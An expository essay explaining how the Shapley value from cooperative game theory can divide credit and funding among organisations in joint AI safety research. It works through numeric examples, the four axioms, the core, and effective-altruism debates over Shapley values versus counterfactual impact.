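# Dividing credit and funding for collaborative AI safety research with the Shapley value

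## How the Shapley value divides the result of a joint project

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group produces among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. It is part of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together and how they might share the proceeds. Each member receives the average of what that member adds by joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could have joined. Economists have used the rule to share joint costs, and political scientists have used it to measure the power of parties in a parliament. More recently, people have proposed it for research that several organisations do together.

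AI safety research, the study of how AI systems can fail or cause harm and how to prevent it, is often a joint project. A company owns the model, outsiders know how to test it, and someone else has the statistical expertise. Together they produce a single paper or tool, which doesn't show how much each of them contributed.

In an invented example, three groups study whether a new language model will help a user plan a cyberattack. A laboratory, L, gives access to the model, an institute, I, designs the tests, and a university group, U, analyses the results. A funder who scores the value of safety results gives the finished study 90, and also estimates what smaller teams would have achieved. L alone would have run a few crude tests, worth 20. I alone could have tried its tests on public models, worth 10. U alone would have had nothing to analyse, so its score is 0.

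| Who takes part | Worth of the result |
|---|---|
| L | 20 |
| I | 10 |
| U | 0 |
| L and I | 60 |
| L and U | 40 |
| I and U | 20 |
| L, I and U | 90 |

Game theorists call L, I and U "players", but "contributors" suits research better. Any subset of them is a coalition, including the full group and the empty set, which produces nothing. The table shows the value function v, which gives each coalition's value. For example, v(LI) = 60. A contributor's marginal contribution to a coalition is the coalition's value with that contributor minus its value without. L adds 20 if it starts alone, 50 if it joins I, 40 if it joins U, and 70 if it joins both.

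A contributor's counterfactual impact is the value that would have been lost without it. This is 90 − 20 = 70 for L, 90 − 40 = 50 for I, and 90 − 60 = 30 for U. Each figure is correct on its own, but together they come to 150, for a study worth 90. A funder who paid every contributor its counterfactual impact would therefore overpay by 60.

One could instead pay each contributor what it added when it joined. These amounts always add up to 90, but they depend on the order in which contributors join. U earns 30 for its analysis if it joins last and nothing for the same analysis if it joins first. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each contributor's amount over all possible orders, of which there are six for three contributors.

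| Order of joining | L adds | I adds | U adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, I, U | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| L, U, I | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| I, L, U | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| I, U, L | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| U, L, I | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| U, I, L | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 45 | 30 | 15 |

So L's share is 45, I's is 30 and U's is 15. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, lines the players up at random, with all orders equally likely, and takes the expected amount that each adds to those already in line. The paper presents the random order as a convenient form for calculation, so the three need not really have joined at random.

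In symbols, for a set N of n contributors, the share of contributor i is

$$\varphi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i. With three contributors, that probability is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single partner and 1/3 for both partners, so L's share is 20/3 + 50/6 + 40/6 + 70/3 = 45. Each additional contributor doubles the number of coalitions, so the table has 1,048,576 entries at 20 contributors, and exact computation is slow for large groups.

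### Where the numbers come from

Only one of the seven figures in the value function is for a study that took place, the one with all three organisations, which the funder judged to be worth 90. The other six are for hypothetical studies by one or two of the organisations.

These guesses affect how the total is divided. If someone persuades the funder that L and U could have managed 50 without I, instead of 40, the total is still 90, but I's share falls by 3⅓, and L and U gain 1⅔ each. This gives I a reason to argue for a low estimate of what L and U could have done without it, and gives L and U a reason to argue for a high one.

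In his 1953 paper, Shapley states three assumptions that he takes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory: utility is objective and transferable, games are cooperative, and the value function adequately represents the game. Money comes close to transferable utility, since U receives the full amount of any money L gives it. Scientific reputation fits the assumption less well, because L can decline its credit for a study but cannot transfer other researchers' esteem to U at a known rate.

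The assumption about the value function is easier to overlook. The entry of 20 for I and U assumes that L's behaviour in the meantime makes no difference to them. If L would have rushed out its own study or lobbied against theirs, a single number could not describe what I and U could achieve. The economist Martin Shubik discusses this problem at length in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (1984). He describes a richer model in which a coalition's worth depends on how everyone outside it has grouped, but this model requires even more hypothetical numbers. He also mentions a simpler reading, in which the value function is a production function defined on sets of resources. This reading fits the invented study well, because model access and test design without analysts produce a result worth 60 whatever the analysts do instead.

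Using the Shapley value also requires deciding who counts as one contributor. L is treated here as a single contributor, although dozens of people may work there. A variant called the Owen value divides the result first among organisations and then among their members.

### Four axioms and a single rule

Shapley justified averaging over imaginary orders by setting out conditions that a fair division should meet and showing that only this rule meets them all. His 1953 paper has three such axioms. Textbooks usually list four because they split in two his condition about "carriers", which are sets that include everyone who makes any difference to the result.

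Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total, here 90. Counterfactual impacts can't serve as shares because they don't meet this requirement. Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that the term "efficiency" is slightly misleading, because a full group can produce less than its parts would have produced separately, and the axiom then divides the smaller total. Research teams sometimes get too big, for example. If adding a fourth organisation led to so many meetings that the study's worth fell to 80, an efficient rule would divide 80.

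Symmetry requires equal shares for contributors who add the same amount to every coalition. Seniority, budget and hours worked matter only through their effect on what a contributor adds. In one of Serrano's examples, a parliament has 100 seats and a motion needs 51 votes to pass. Two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold a single seat each. Any two of the three largest parties can pass a motion together, but none of them can do so alone, even with the support of all three single-seat parties. The party with 5 seats is therefore as useful to a coalition as a party with 46, and each of the three receives a third of the power. Similarly, a two-person team with a rare skill can be as useful to a collaboration as a large laboratory, and so receive an equal share.

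The three single-seat parties in that parliament add nothing to any coalition, so they are null contributors and receive nothing. In research, an honorary author, named on the paper only as a courtesy, also receives nothing under this axiom. But a contributor who adds something to even one coalition is not null. U is not null, even though it produces nothing alone, because it adds 20 to L, 10 to I and 30 to the two together. A reviewer whose comments would have improved only one of the possible versions of the study is not null either.

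Additivity requires that if L, I and U run a second study with its own value function, their shares for the two studies together equal the sum of their shares for each. A funder can then assess each study separately or all of them once a year, and nobody gains from bundling or splitting projects. *The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) interprets a closely related condition in terms of chance, using the example of a cricket match in which a player's expected payoff before the toss equals the average of the payoffs after winning and after losing it. Researchers are in the same position when they agree on shares before they know whether their tests will find anything. Additivity assumes that the projects' values can simply be added. If the second study reuses software from the first, the value of the two together is not the sum of their separate values.

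Of the four axioms, additivity has the weakest claim to be about fairness. Serrano calls it a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. But without it, the other three axioms don't single out the Shapley value. A rival rule could scale the counterfactual impacts of 70, 50 and 30 down so that they add up to 90, giving shares of 42, 30 and 18. This rule looks reasonable and satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null axiom in this example. However, it violates additivity, and the proof that the Shapley value is unique shows where.

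The proof begins with the simplest kind of joint project, one that is worth nothing unless every member of some set takes part. Suppose a piece of work is worth 30 and needs both L and I, while U makes no difference to it. By the null axiom, U receives 0. L and I are interchangeable, so by symmetry they receive equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to 30. The axioms therefore require that L and I receive 15 each.

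Every value function is a sum of such projects. The first parts are what each contributor produces alone, which is 20 for L, 10 for I and 0 for U. L and I together produce 60, which is 30 more than they produce separately, so the part that needs both is 30. L and U together produce 40, which is 20 more than they produce separately, so their part is 20. The same subtraction gives 10 for I and U. These parts add up to 90, which is what all three produce together, so no part needs all three.

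| Part of the result | Worth | L | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs L only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs I only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Needs L and I | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Needs L and U | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Needs I and U | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 45 | 30 | 15 |

By additivity, each participant's share of the whole project is the total of their column, which again gives 45, 30 and 15. The rival rule also splits each small project equally among the participants that project needs, so it would give the same totals if it were additive. It gives 42, 30 and 18 instead, so it is not additive.

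A full proof must also show that every value function can be decomposed into elementary projects in exactly one way. Narahari shows this with linear algebra. For n contributors there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, and so 2ⁿ − 1 elementary projects. None of these is a combination of the others, so together they form a basis for all value functions. The last step is to check that the average over orders satisfies the axioms, since otherwise no rule would. Efficiency, for example, holds because the additions sum to 90 in each of the six orders, so their averages also sum to 90.

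A part can be negative. If L and I would each have written much the same software, their joint result is worth less than the sum of their separate results, and the Shapley value subtracts half of the overlap from each of their shares. The decomposition also shows why the counterfactual impacts add up to 150. Removing either L or I loses the whole 30 that needs both, so counterfactual impact credits the full 30 to each of them. The parts that need two contributors are worth 60 in total, and counting them twice raises the sum from 90 to 150.

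Readers who find additivity unconvincing can derive the Shapley value without it. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) replaced additivity and the null axiom with a single condition, strong monotonicity. It requires that if a contributor's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large under one value function as under another for the same group, the contributor's share must be at least as large too. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency.

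To see what the condition rules out, suppose I and U discover a way of working together that is worth 30 more, with or without L. The value of their joint result rises from 20 to 50, and that of the full study from 90 to 120. L adds as much to every coalition as it did before, so its Shapley value stays at 45, while I and U gain 15 each. Under the rival rule, L's portion becomes 120 × 70/210 = 40, so L loses 2 because its partners got better at something that doesn't involve L. This seems a much stronger objection to the rival rule than its failure to add up across projects.

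Monotonicity concerns marginal contributions, though, and these can rise for reasons other than a contributor's own effort. If U improves its analysis and raises the value of the full study from 90 to 102, while every smaller team's result stays the same, the extra 12 needs all three contributors, so the rule gives each of them 4. Whether this is fair to U depends on what one thinks shares are for, since U did all the additional work but would have had nothing to improve without the model and the tests.

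### When part of the group could do better alone

The axioms are an outsider's criteria for a division, but L and I might instead ask whether they would do better without U. The core is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least as much as it could have produced on its own. Francis Edgeworth described the idea for markets in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959.

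The division 45, 30 and 15 lies in the core because no contributor or pair receives less than it could produce on its own. L, I and U would produce 20, 10 and 0 alone. L and I together receive 75 and could have produced 60, L and U receive 60 and could have produced 40, and I and U receive 45 and could have produced 20. Many other divisions are also in the core, so it limits what the three can agree on without determining a single division. For example, one gives L 70 and the others 10 each, and another gives L only 20, I 40 and U 30.

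In this study, each contributor adds more when it joins a larger coalition. Game theorists call such value functions convex, and for them the Shapley value always lies in the core. For other value functions, it may lie outside the core. Shapley's 1967 paper gives the example of a market for gloves in which a pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If two people each own a right glove and a third owns a left glove, the Shapley value gives each right-glove owner 1/6 of a dollar and the left-glove owner 2/3. The left-glove owner and either right-glove owner therefore receive 5/6 of a dollar between them, though they could make the full dollar without the third person.

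Suppose a laboratory can complete a study worth 90 with either of two equally good institutes. The Shapley value gives the laboratory 60 and each institute 15. This division is not in the core, because the laboratory and one institute receive 75 together but could share 90 by leaving the other out. The only division in the core gives the laboratory everything, because each institute can always undercut the other. It is hard to call that fair to the institutes when the study cannot happen without at least one of them. Shapley remarks that the value gives the side of the market with more members some credit for its bargaining power, whereas competitive prices would leave it with nothing.

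Sometimes no division is stable, so the core is empty. This happens when any two of three teams can do the whole job. Under any division, some pair receives less than the full amount and could take all of it by leaving the third team out. The Shapley value still gives each team a third. Serrano treats the core mainly as a prediction of what groups will accept when they are free to regroup, and the Shapley value as a recommendation.

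### Credit, money and what to do next

The shares 45, 30 and 15 could record who deserves credit for the finished study, determine how a funder pays out money, or help the three organisations decide what to work on next. These uses are easy to confuse, and an argument for one may not support another.

Shubik met the same difficulty inside companies. In 1962 he suggested treating Shapley's axioms as accounting conventions for assigning joint costs and setting internal prices in a firm whose divisions make their own decisions. Looking back in 1984, he stressed that the people involved see the task very differently. Accountants want the books to balance and every cost to be assigned. Economists who think in terms of marginal changes may ask why anyone should assign overheads at all, and worry mostly that an arbitrary assignment will distort decisions. Shubik concluded that no single accounting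 scheme can serve all these purposes.

Recording credit for past work is closest to the accountant's task. The main requirement is that the same achievement should not appear in full in three annual reports, so efficiency, which makes the shares add up to the total, matters a great deal. The core hardly matters, because the study is over and nobody can leave it.

The funder's budget need not match the value of the work. With a prize of $450,000, the funder would scale the shares to $225,000, $150,000 and $75,000. Contributors can also refuse a proposed division. Serrano describes a bargaining model by Hart and Mas-Colell that allows for refusals and leads to the same shares. A lottery picks one contributor to propose a division. If all the others accept, they carry it out. If anyone refuses, there is a fixed probability that the proposer drops out with nothing and the rest continue without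 the proposer's resources. Otherwise, the lottery runs again.

The simplest version, in which a refusal always removes the proposer, can be worked out by hand for L, I and U. If L proposes and is refused, I and U are left with a study worth 20, from which they can expect 15 and 5. L therefore offers them those amounts and keeps 70. By the same reasoning, I keeps 50 when it proposes, leaving 30 for L and 10 for U, and U keeps 30 when it proposes, leaving 35 for L and 25 for I. Each proposer keeps its counterfactual impact, but each has only a one-in-three chance of proposing. L's average is (70 + 30 + 35)/3 = 45, I's is 30 and U's is 15.

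These are expectations, formed before anyone knows who will propose, which is close to the purpose Shapley had in mind. In his 1953 paper, he asked what the prospect of playing a game is worth to a player, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, still describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. The idea of using it to divide credit for work already done came later.

When a group chooses its next project, it should compare counterfactual contributions rather than Shapley shares, because the other groups have usually already made their choices. Suppose groups L and I will produce 60 together whatever U does, and U can either join them or spend the same months on separate work worth 25. Joining adds 30 and brings the total to 90, while separate work brings it to 85, so U should join. If U sought the largest Shapley share instead, it would compare 15 from joining with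 25 from separate work and decline to join.

The funder can fix this by including what U could earn elsewhere in the value function. U alone is then worth 25 instead of 0, L and U are worth 45 (they do better working separately), and I and U are worth 35. U's share of the 90 rises to 26⅔, which is more than the 25 it could earn elsewhere. But to set these values, the funder has to find out what else U could have been doing, and U has a strong incentive to exaggerate how much that was worth.

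## Dividing credit between charities and donors

Charities and their donors often face U's choice between joining a shared project and working alone. The longest argument about which measure should guide them has taken place in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how money and time can do the most good. Its members usually judge a donation by its counterfactual impact. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, warned that several organisations can then claim the same donation. Suppose someone hears about the movement from one charity, signs the giving pledges of two others, and donates $1,000 on the advice of a fourth. If each charity spent $500 on this, each can report that it raised $1,000 for $500, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

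A year later, Nuño Sempere (2019) proposed in *Shapley values* that altruists try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact.

### Sempere's examples

Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to give away. Project P costs $2,000 and yields 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and yield 10 units each. If both donors give to P, the world gains 15 units, and because P needs both donations, each donor has a counterfactual impact of 15. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, the world gains 20 units, but each has a counterfactual impact of only 10. Donors who each want to maximize their own counterfactual impact will therefore prefer the worse outcome. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the first case and 10 in the second, so donors who maximize their Shapley values will prefer the better outcome.

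Dividing each counterfactual impact by the number of donors to the same project would have given the same figures here, but this method doesn't work when contributors can replace each other. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time. If either hadn't invented it, the other still would have, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, and rescaling two zeros can't make them add up to the value of calculus. The Shapley value gives each of them half, because whoever comes first in a random order adds all the value and the other adds none.

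Sempere sees a similar problem in the ratings of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. GiveWell listed the Iodine Global Network, which promotes iodised salt, as a standout charity but not a recommended one. If another organisation would have taken the network's place, the network's counterfactual impact would be 0 and its Shapley value would be half the benefit. But 0 seems the relevant number for a donor with money to give today, because people would get their iodine even without the network.

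Funders also change each other's plans. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets, and the Gates Foundation follows with $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of nets, AMF alone would have achieved 1 million, Gates alone 200,000, and the two together 1.4 million. Their counterfactual impacts are 1.2 million and 400,000, which add up to 200,000 more than they achieved together. Their Shapley values are 1.1 million and 300,000.

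In another of these cases, AMF spends $1 million on nets, but Britain's Department for International Development would have bought $500,000 worth if AMF had not acted, and can't use that money for anything else. AMF's spending therefore adds only $500,000 worth of nets. Its Shapley value is $750,000, and the department gets the other $250,000 of credit because it was available to buy nets. This is odd as a record of who did what, since the department bought none.

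The hiring example has the same oddity on a larger scale. An organisation has one vacancy, which will produce 100 units of good once filled, and seven equally qualified applicants who have nothing else to do. The organisation's counterfactual impact is 100 and each applicant's is 0. The Shapley value averages what each party adds over every order in which the eight could join. The organisation adds 100 unless it comes first, which happens in one order out of eight, so it receives 87.5. The applicants split the remaining 12.5, or about 1.79 each. Sempere prints 85.71 and 2.38, which are the values for six applicants. With n applicants, the organisation's fraction is n/(n+1), which agrees with his figures of 75 for three applicants and 66.66 for two. He guesses, without a proof, that the fraction is (n−1)/n, which is right only if n also counts the organisation.

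He infers that much of the credit for a job's impact goes to whoever created the job. But six of the seven applicants never do the job, and each of them gets as much credit as the one who does.

Shares also depend on how many parties the analyst counts. Suppose saving a life takes AMF to deliver the nets, GiveWell to research AMF, the philosopher Peter Singer to popularise the idea, and a donor with $5,000. If any of the four were missing, the life would not be saved, so the donation has a counterfactual impact of one life and a Shapley value of a quarter of a life. A donor who wants a Shapley value of one life must pay $20,000. With a hundred necessary parties, it would cost $500,000.

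Sempere defends the higher price by supposing that each of the four spent $5,000, so that saving one more life would cost $20,000. That is true only if all four have to spend again, but Singer doesn't have to write another book for every donation, and GiveWell's research on AMF serves many donors at once. Once the other three have done their work, the donor's next $5,000 saves a life. A donor with $10,000 who went by the higher price would prefer a charity that saves a life for $10,000 without any partners, and would save one person instead of two.

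The vaccination example shows how much the result depends on the number of parties counted. An Indian state spends $60 million and vaccinates 3 million people. A small charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and another 500,000 people come. Since reminders are useless without clinics and these people would not have come without reminders, the two parties split the 500,000 equally, whichever of them started first. This makes the charity's cost $0.40 per vaccination. If the government is counted as ten necessary agencies, however, the charity is credited with only an eleventh of the 500,000, and its cost rises to $2.20, even though it sent the same reminders to the same people. The charity still looks much cheaper than the government, whose cost is about $18 per vaccination in the first case and $17 in the second, but if their costs had been closer, the change in counting could easily have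 reversed their ranking.

### Whether the largest share means the largest total

Sempere also makes the general claim that if agents each maximise their own Shapley value per dollar, together they achieve the most good per dollar. In his example, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 that needs all of them or each do a separate project worth 10. The joint project gives each person a counterfactual impact of 100 but a Shapley value of only 5. If they maximise counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project and produce 100 in total, instead of the 200 they would produce by maximising Shapley value and working separately.

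In his informal proof, every dollar is a separate agent. Money goes first to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar, then to those with the next highest, and so on. He takes this to maximise the total. Because the Shapley value does not depend on order, he concludes that donors who divide their own budgets will reach the same distribution.

The ranking step fails when projects have a fixed size. Suppose three donors have $1 each. Project A needs exactly $2 and is worth 20, so its donors receive 10 each in credit. Project B needs all $3 and is worth 27, so its donors would receive 9 each. Two donors choose A, the third has nothing to fund, and the total is 20 when it could have been 27. Ranking by value per dollar works if projects can use any amount of money and every dollar adds the same value. But then a dollar's Shapley value equals its counterfactual impact, so donors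 gain nothing by using the Shapley value instead.

The step about order is just as weak, because a good decision often depends on who moves first, which the shares ignore. A counterexample from the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site where the proposal appeared, concerns a donor with $5,000. One programme will save three lives, has no use for more than $5,000, and has a 99.9% chance of getting it from someone else. Another will save one life, and nobody else will fund it. Either donor could fund the larger programme alone, as in the Newton and Leibniz example, so each donor's share would be 1.5 lives. The donor's share for funding the smaller programme would be 1 life. A donor who follows the shares therefore funds the larger programme, and three lives are saved in total. If the donor funded the smaller one instead, the expected total would be 3.997.

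Assigning each coalition the best result it could have achieved fixes the calculation, as in U's case. Either donor alone could have saved three people, and the two together can save four. The donors now get more credit for the better choice, since each receives 2 if they save four people but only 1.5 if both back the larger programme and save three.

This will happen whenever the rest of the value function stays fixed. In the Shapley formula, the value of the full group's result appears only once in each contributor's share, with a weight of 1/n. If a contributor's choice changes that result, v(N), and leaves the entries for the smaller coalitions alone, then

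$$\varphi_i=\frac{v(N)}{n}+\text{constant}$$

and the option with the largest share is also the one with the largest total. It is the option that counterfactual reasoning recommends as well. Alice and Bob fit the pattern, since each could have produced 10 alone and each receives half of whatever they produce together. If Bob has already given his money to P, Alice can bring the total to 15 by joining him or to 10 by funding Q. Her shares are 7.5 and 5, so she should join him.

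The two measures therefore give different advice only when someone changes the rest of the table, or the list of contributors, for each option. This answers the counterexamples to the Shapley value but makes it of little use as a guide to action, because a donor has to know the total under each option to compute the shares, and can already choose by comparing those totals.

### Counterfactuals and cooperation

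In 1984 Derek Parfit attacked a simpler way of dividing credit, the "share of the total" view, on which people who bring about a result together each count an equal part of it. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post, restates his case. Four people can save a hundred lives together, but will save nobody if one of them stays away. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save fifty people alone. The view credits each person with only 25 lives for the joint rescue, so it favors leaving to save fifty, even though that means 50 people are saved instead of 100.

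The Shapley value also gives the fourth person a share of 25 if the value function leaves out the solo rescue. If the value function includes it, the fourth person's share is 62.5 for staying and 50 for leaving, so this version gives the right answer in Parfit's case.

The case is harder if each of the four could instead save fifty people alone. Working separately, they would save 200 people, but each may join the joint mission because a hundred lives are at stake in it. The 2026 post argues that each person must consider what the others would do. If the others would abandon the mission once one person withdraws, withdrawing leads to 200 lives saved. If they would go on the mission regardless, joining is right because it saves a hundred people instead of fifty. The post concludes that every apparent counterexample to counterfactual reasoning can be resolved this way.

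That is sound advice for each of the four, but they can't learn from it how to reach 200. The table shows the total good in Alice and Bob's case for each pair of choices.

| | Bob gives to P | Bob gives to R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives to P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice gives to Q | 10 | 20 |

If Alice and Bob each expect the other to give to P, counterfactual reasoning will keep them both giving to P, because neither can improve on 15 by switching alone. But it doesn't lead them to P in the first place, contrary to what Sempere's account suggests. Alice should choose P only if she thinks the chance that Bob will choose it is above two in three.

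As a compromise, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested using Shapley values only while the other parties' decisions are still "live", and treating decisions already made as part of the circumstances. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim accepts this but argues that other people's decisions are live much more often than effective altruists assume. The movement has become a large funder, and other large funders adjust their budgets to it year after year. Even a donor who pays last this year will deal with the same partners next year.

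Manheim criticises donors' attitudes as well as their arithmetic. Some effective altruists talk of "non-EA money", which they want spent first so that they can save their own. GiveWell has examined whether its grants lead two large malaria funders, the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, to give less, and lowers its estimate of its own impact if they do. Manheim thinks this treats partners as opponents. He also objects to the claim that a donor has saved a life for $5,000, because local organisations hand out the bed nets, health officials collect malaria data, somebody else pays for distribution, and families have to use the nets.

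Each of these facts is a stronger reason to share credit than to change where the money goes. If GiveWell's grants cause another funder to withdraw, they add fewer nets than GiveWell paid for, and a donor would be wrong to ignore this. Manheim can still fairly say that GiveWell might do better to negotiate with the other funders than to predict what they will do.

He also gives an example in which three teams try to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. If every team counts only that case, the total is 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%. Manheim points out that if a vaccine is worth only three times the bar for funding, nobody will fund any of the teams. A commenter replied that the 12.5% figure assumes the other two teams will certainly go ahead. If they are about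 to drop out for the same reason, the figure is too low, and for a team working alone it is 50%.

The Shapley value does no better with Manheim's numbers. Each team's equal share of the 87.5% chance of success is about 29%. If success is worth three times what a team costs, that share is worth only 0.875 times the team's cost, so all three teams drop out again. The best plan is to run exactly one team, for an expected return of 1.5 times its cost.

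With a more valuable vaccine, the error is in the opposite direction. The commenter set the value of success at 8 and the cost of each team at 2.

| Teams taking part | Expected value | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

With three teams, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 after costs. Because this is above zero, all three take part, and the net gain is 1 instead of a possible 2. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that a positive share only shows that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that teams should compare their Shapley value per unit of cost with what they could achieve elsewhere. Here that value is 7/6. But if every team could achieve 1.5 per unit of cost elsewhere, all three would leave, including the first, whose work on the vaccine would have returned 2 per unit.

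The commenter proposed that the three teams talk to each other and agree on how many should go ahead. They would then act as a single agent, for which the Shapley value and counterfactual impact are the same. Manheim agreed that a fully aligned group can choose its own numbers, but said that alignment isn't always that easy and that a decision-maker often controls only one of the parties. Later in the discussion he conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for choosing what to fund. But he did not accept the advice to "just model counterfactuals better", which he thought amounted to telling people to get the right answer.

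Many of the critics would use counterfactuals to decide what to do, counting the effects of a choice on other people's choices, and keep Shapley values for dividing credit. A reader of the 2026 post uses this distinction to defend the philosopher Leif Wenar, whom the post accuses of Parfit's mistake. Wenar had asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy whose mother chose to trust the aid workers and use the net. The reader points out that this question is about dividing a fixed amount of credit fairly, while Parfit's argument was about what to do. Wenar and Parfit could therefore both be right, since a donor can believe that the boy would have died without the donation and still give his mother a share of the credit.

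### Benefits that come in lumps

Whichever measure donors prefer, they need some estimate of what a contribution adds. Evaluators often divide a programme's past benefits by its costs and expect the next dollar to do about as well as the last. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this "myopic marginalism". The method is reasonable for bed nets, since one more net does about as much good as the one before.

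In their example of where it goes wrong, a farmer needs to clear lumps of hardened magma from her field. One person can't lift a lump, but two can. The first worker to arrive adds nothing and the second adds a whole lifted lump, although they are equally strong. If she judged labour by the first worker's output, she would never hire anybody. The Shapley value credits each worker with half a lump, because each arrives second in half of the possible orders.

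Campaigns against harmful social norms can have the same structure. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up. The first people to break such a norm are usually worse off for it, while the person who brings their number to the tipping point causes everyone else to follow. An evaluator who measures a campaign before the tipping point will find that it has achieved nothing, even if it is about to succeed.

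Côté and Steuwer think that the Shapley value would in principle give the right estimate for such campaigns, but that donors almost never have the information to compute it. The farmer knows that lifting a lump takes two people, but a campaigner doesn't know how many people have to change their minds. Past campaigns are few and hard to compare. For example, people have only ever practised footbinding in China. The threshold is easier to estimate in some other cases. A water treatment plant is useless until someone has paid the whole cost of building it, but engineers can say what that cost is.

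Even with full information, the value function does more to solve the problem than the Shapley value does. Suppose a safety standard for AI takes hold once 10 of 50 developers adopt it, that this would be worth 1,000, and that persuading a developer costs 50. Persuading ten costs 500, so the campaign is worth running. But because the 50 developers are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of 20, which is less than the cost of persuading it. A campaigner who compared each developer's share with that cost would give up, while one who knew that ten developers were enough could decide correctly without calculating the shares.

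Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors may reasonably support either kind of programme. For the lumpy kind, they say donors should look at rougher signs, such as whether an organisation is transparent, well run and good at meeting its own goals. They add that even unreliable estimates of Shapley values may reliably favour some programmes over others. In the study by L, I and U, for example, an error of 10 in the estimate for any one of the smaller teams changes no share by more than 3⅓, so L still comes first and U last.

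### Choosing and crediting safety research

Much safety research is lumpy, as in the farmer's case. U's analysts had nothing to work on until someone else supplied a model or tests, and a funder who judged them by what they could produce alone would never have paid for any analysis. Other work resembles the invention of calculus, as when two laboratories independently write nearly the same testing software. So the cases that cause problems for simple counterfactual accounting do arise in this field, but it's harder to say how often, because both sides of the dispute argue mainly from invented numbers.

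The critics of Shapley values have the better argument when a funder is choosing the next grant, because the other groups' plans are usually settled by then, as they were when U chose between joint and separate work. Dividing the result by the number of partners would only penalise projects that build on other people's work, just as using the $20,000 price penalises a donation that saves a life for $5,000.

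Manheim's warning applies more to other funders. When a few foundations support the same research groups and watch each other's grants, each may hold back in the hope that another will pay, and a good project may get nothing. Foundations that share a goal can agree on who pays for what, as the vaccine teams should. A similar agreement is harder for developers, who compete with each other and may disagree about what a safety result is worth. One commenter on Manheim's post would use Shapley values only when everyone agrees on the value the group creates.

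Another commenter there notes that duplicate work isn't always redundant. Many people in the United States, China and Russia would have distrusted a Covid vaccine from either of the other two countries, so each country had a reason to develop its own. Similarly, if two governments distrust each other's testing, two national institutes that run the same tests on the same model may each have a large counterfactual impact.

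Shares that add up to the total value remain useful for recording credit once a study is finished, but they depend on who else could have paid. In a model by Sempere, a large foundation supports 250 projects, ten small ones support 20 each, and each project is worth 1% less than the one before. The large foundation receives 7.89% of the credit. If it is the only funder and supports all 450 projects, it receives 50%, because no project would have had another source of money. The work and its value are the same in both cases. A safety funder that dominates its field would therefore look far more important on this measure than one that works alongside other funders, even if it spent its money no better.

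Credit also tends to bring money, and a funder who pays people according to their Shapley values gives them a reason to choose projects by those values after all. As a precaution, the funder can fix the estimates for all the smaller teams before the work begins. Under the formula with the weight of 1/n, a contributor's choices can then raise its share only by raising the value of the finished study. L, I and U would still each keep only a third of any value they added, so U would have no financial reason to spend 5 on an improvement worth 12, because it would receive only 4.

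## Dividing credit between the coauthors of a paper

The funder of the study by L, I and U had an estimate for every smaller team, but a later reader of the published paper has only a list of names. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, have for decades divided credit from little more than such lists, and several have used the Shapley value.

The order of the names on a paper is a poor guide to how much each author contributed. Economists usually list authors alphabetically, while computer scientists tend to put the person who led the work first and the senior adviser last. First and last authors also tend to do different kinds of work, which a single ranking can't show. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting language that lets them define their own shorthand commands, and an author's habitual commands can help identify which parts they wrote. *Writing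 Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Yang, Pei and Wu, 2025) used these commands to infer who wrote what in 730,914 papers, and found that first authors concentrated on methods and results, and last authors on introductions and discussions. This evidence is imperfect too. Of the authors the method identified as writers, 88% had described themselves that way in published contribution statements, but the method missed 31% of those who had. It also detects only writing, so it would miss someone who built a study's software but wrote none of the paper.

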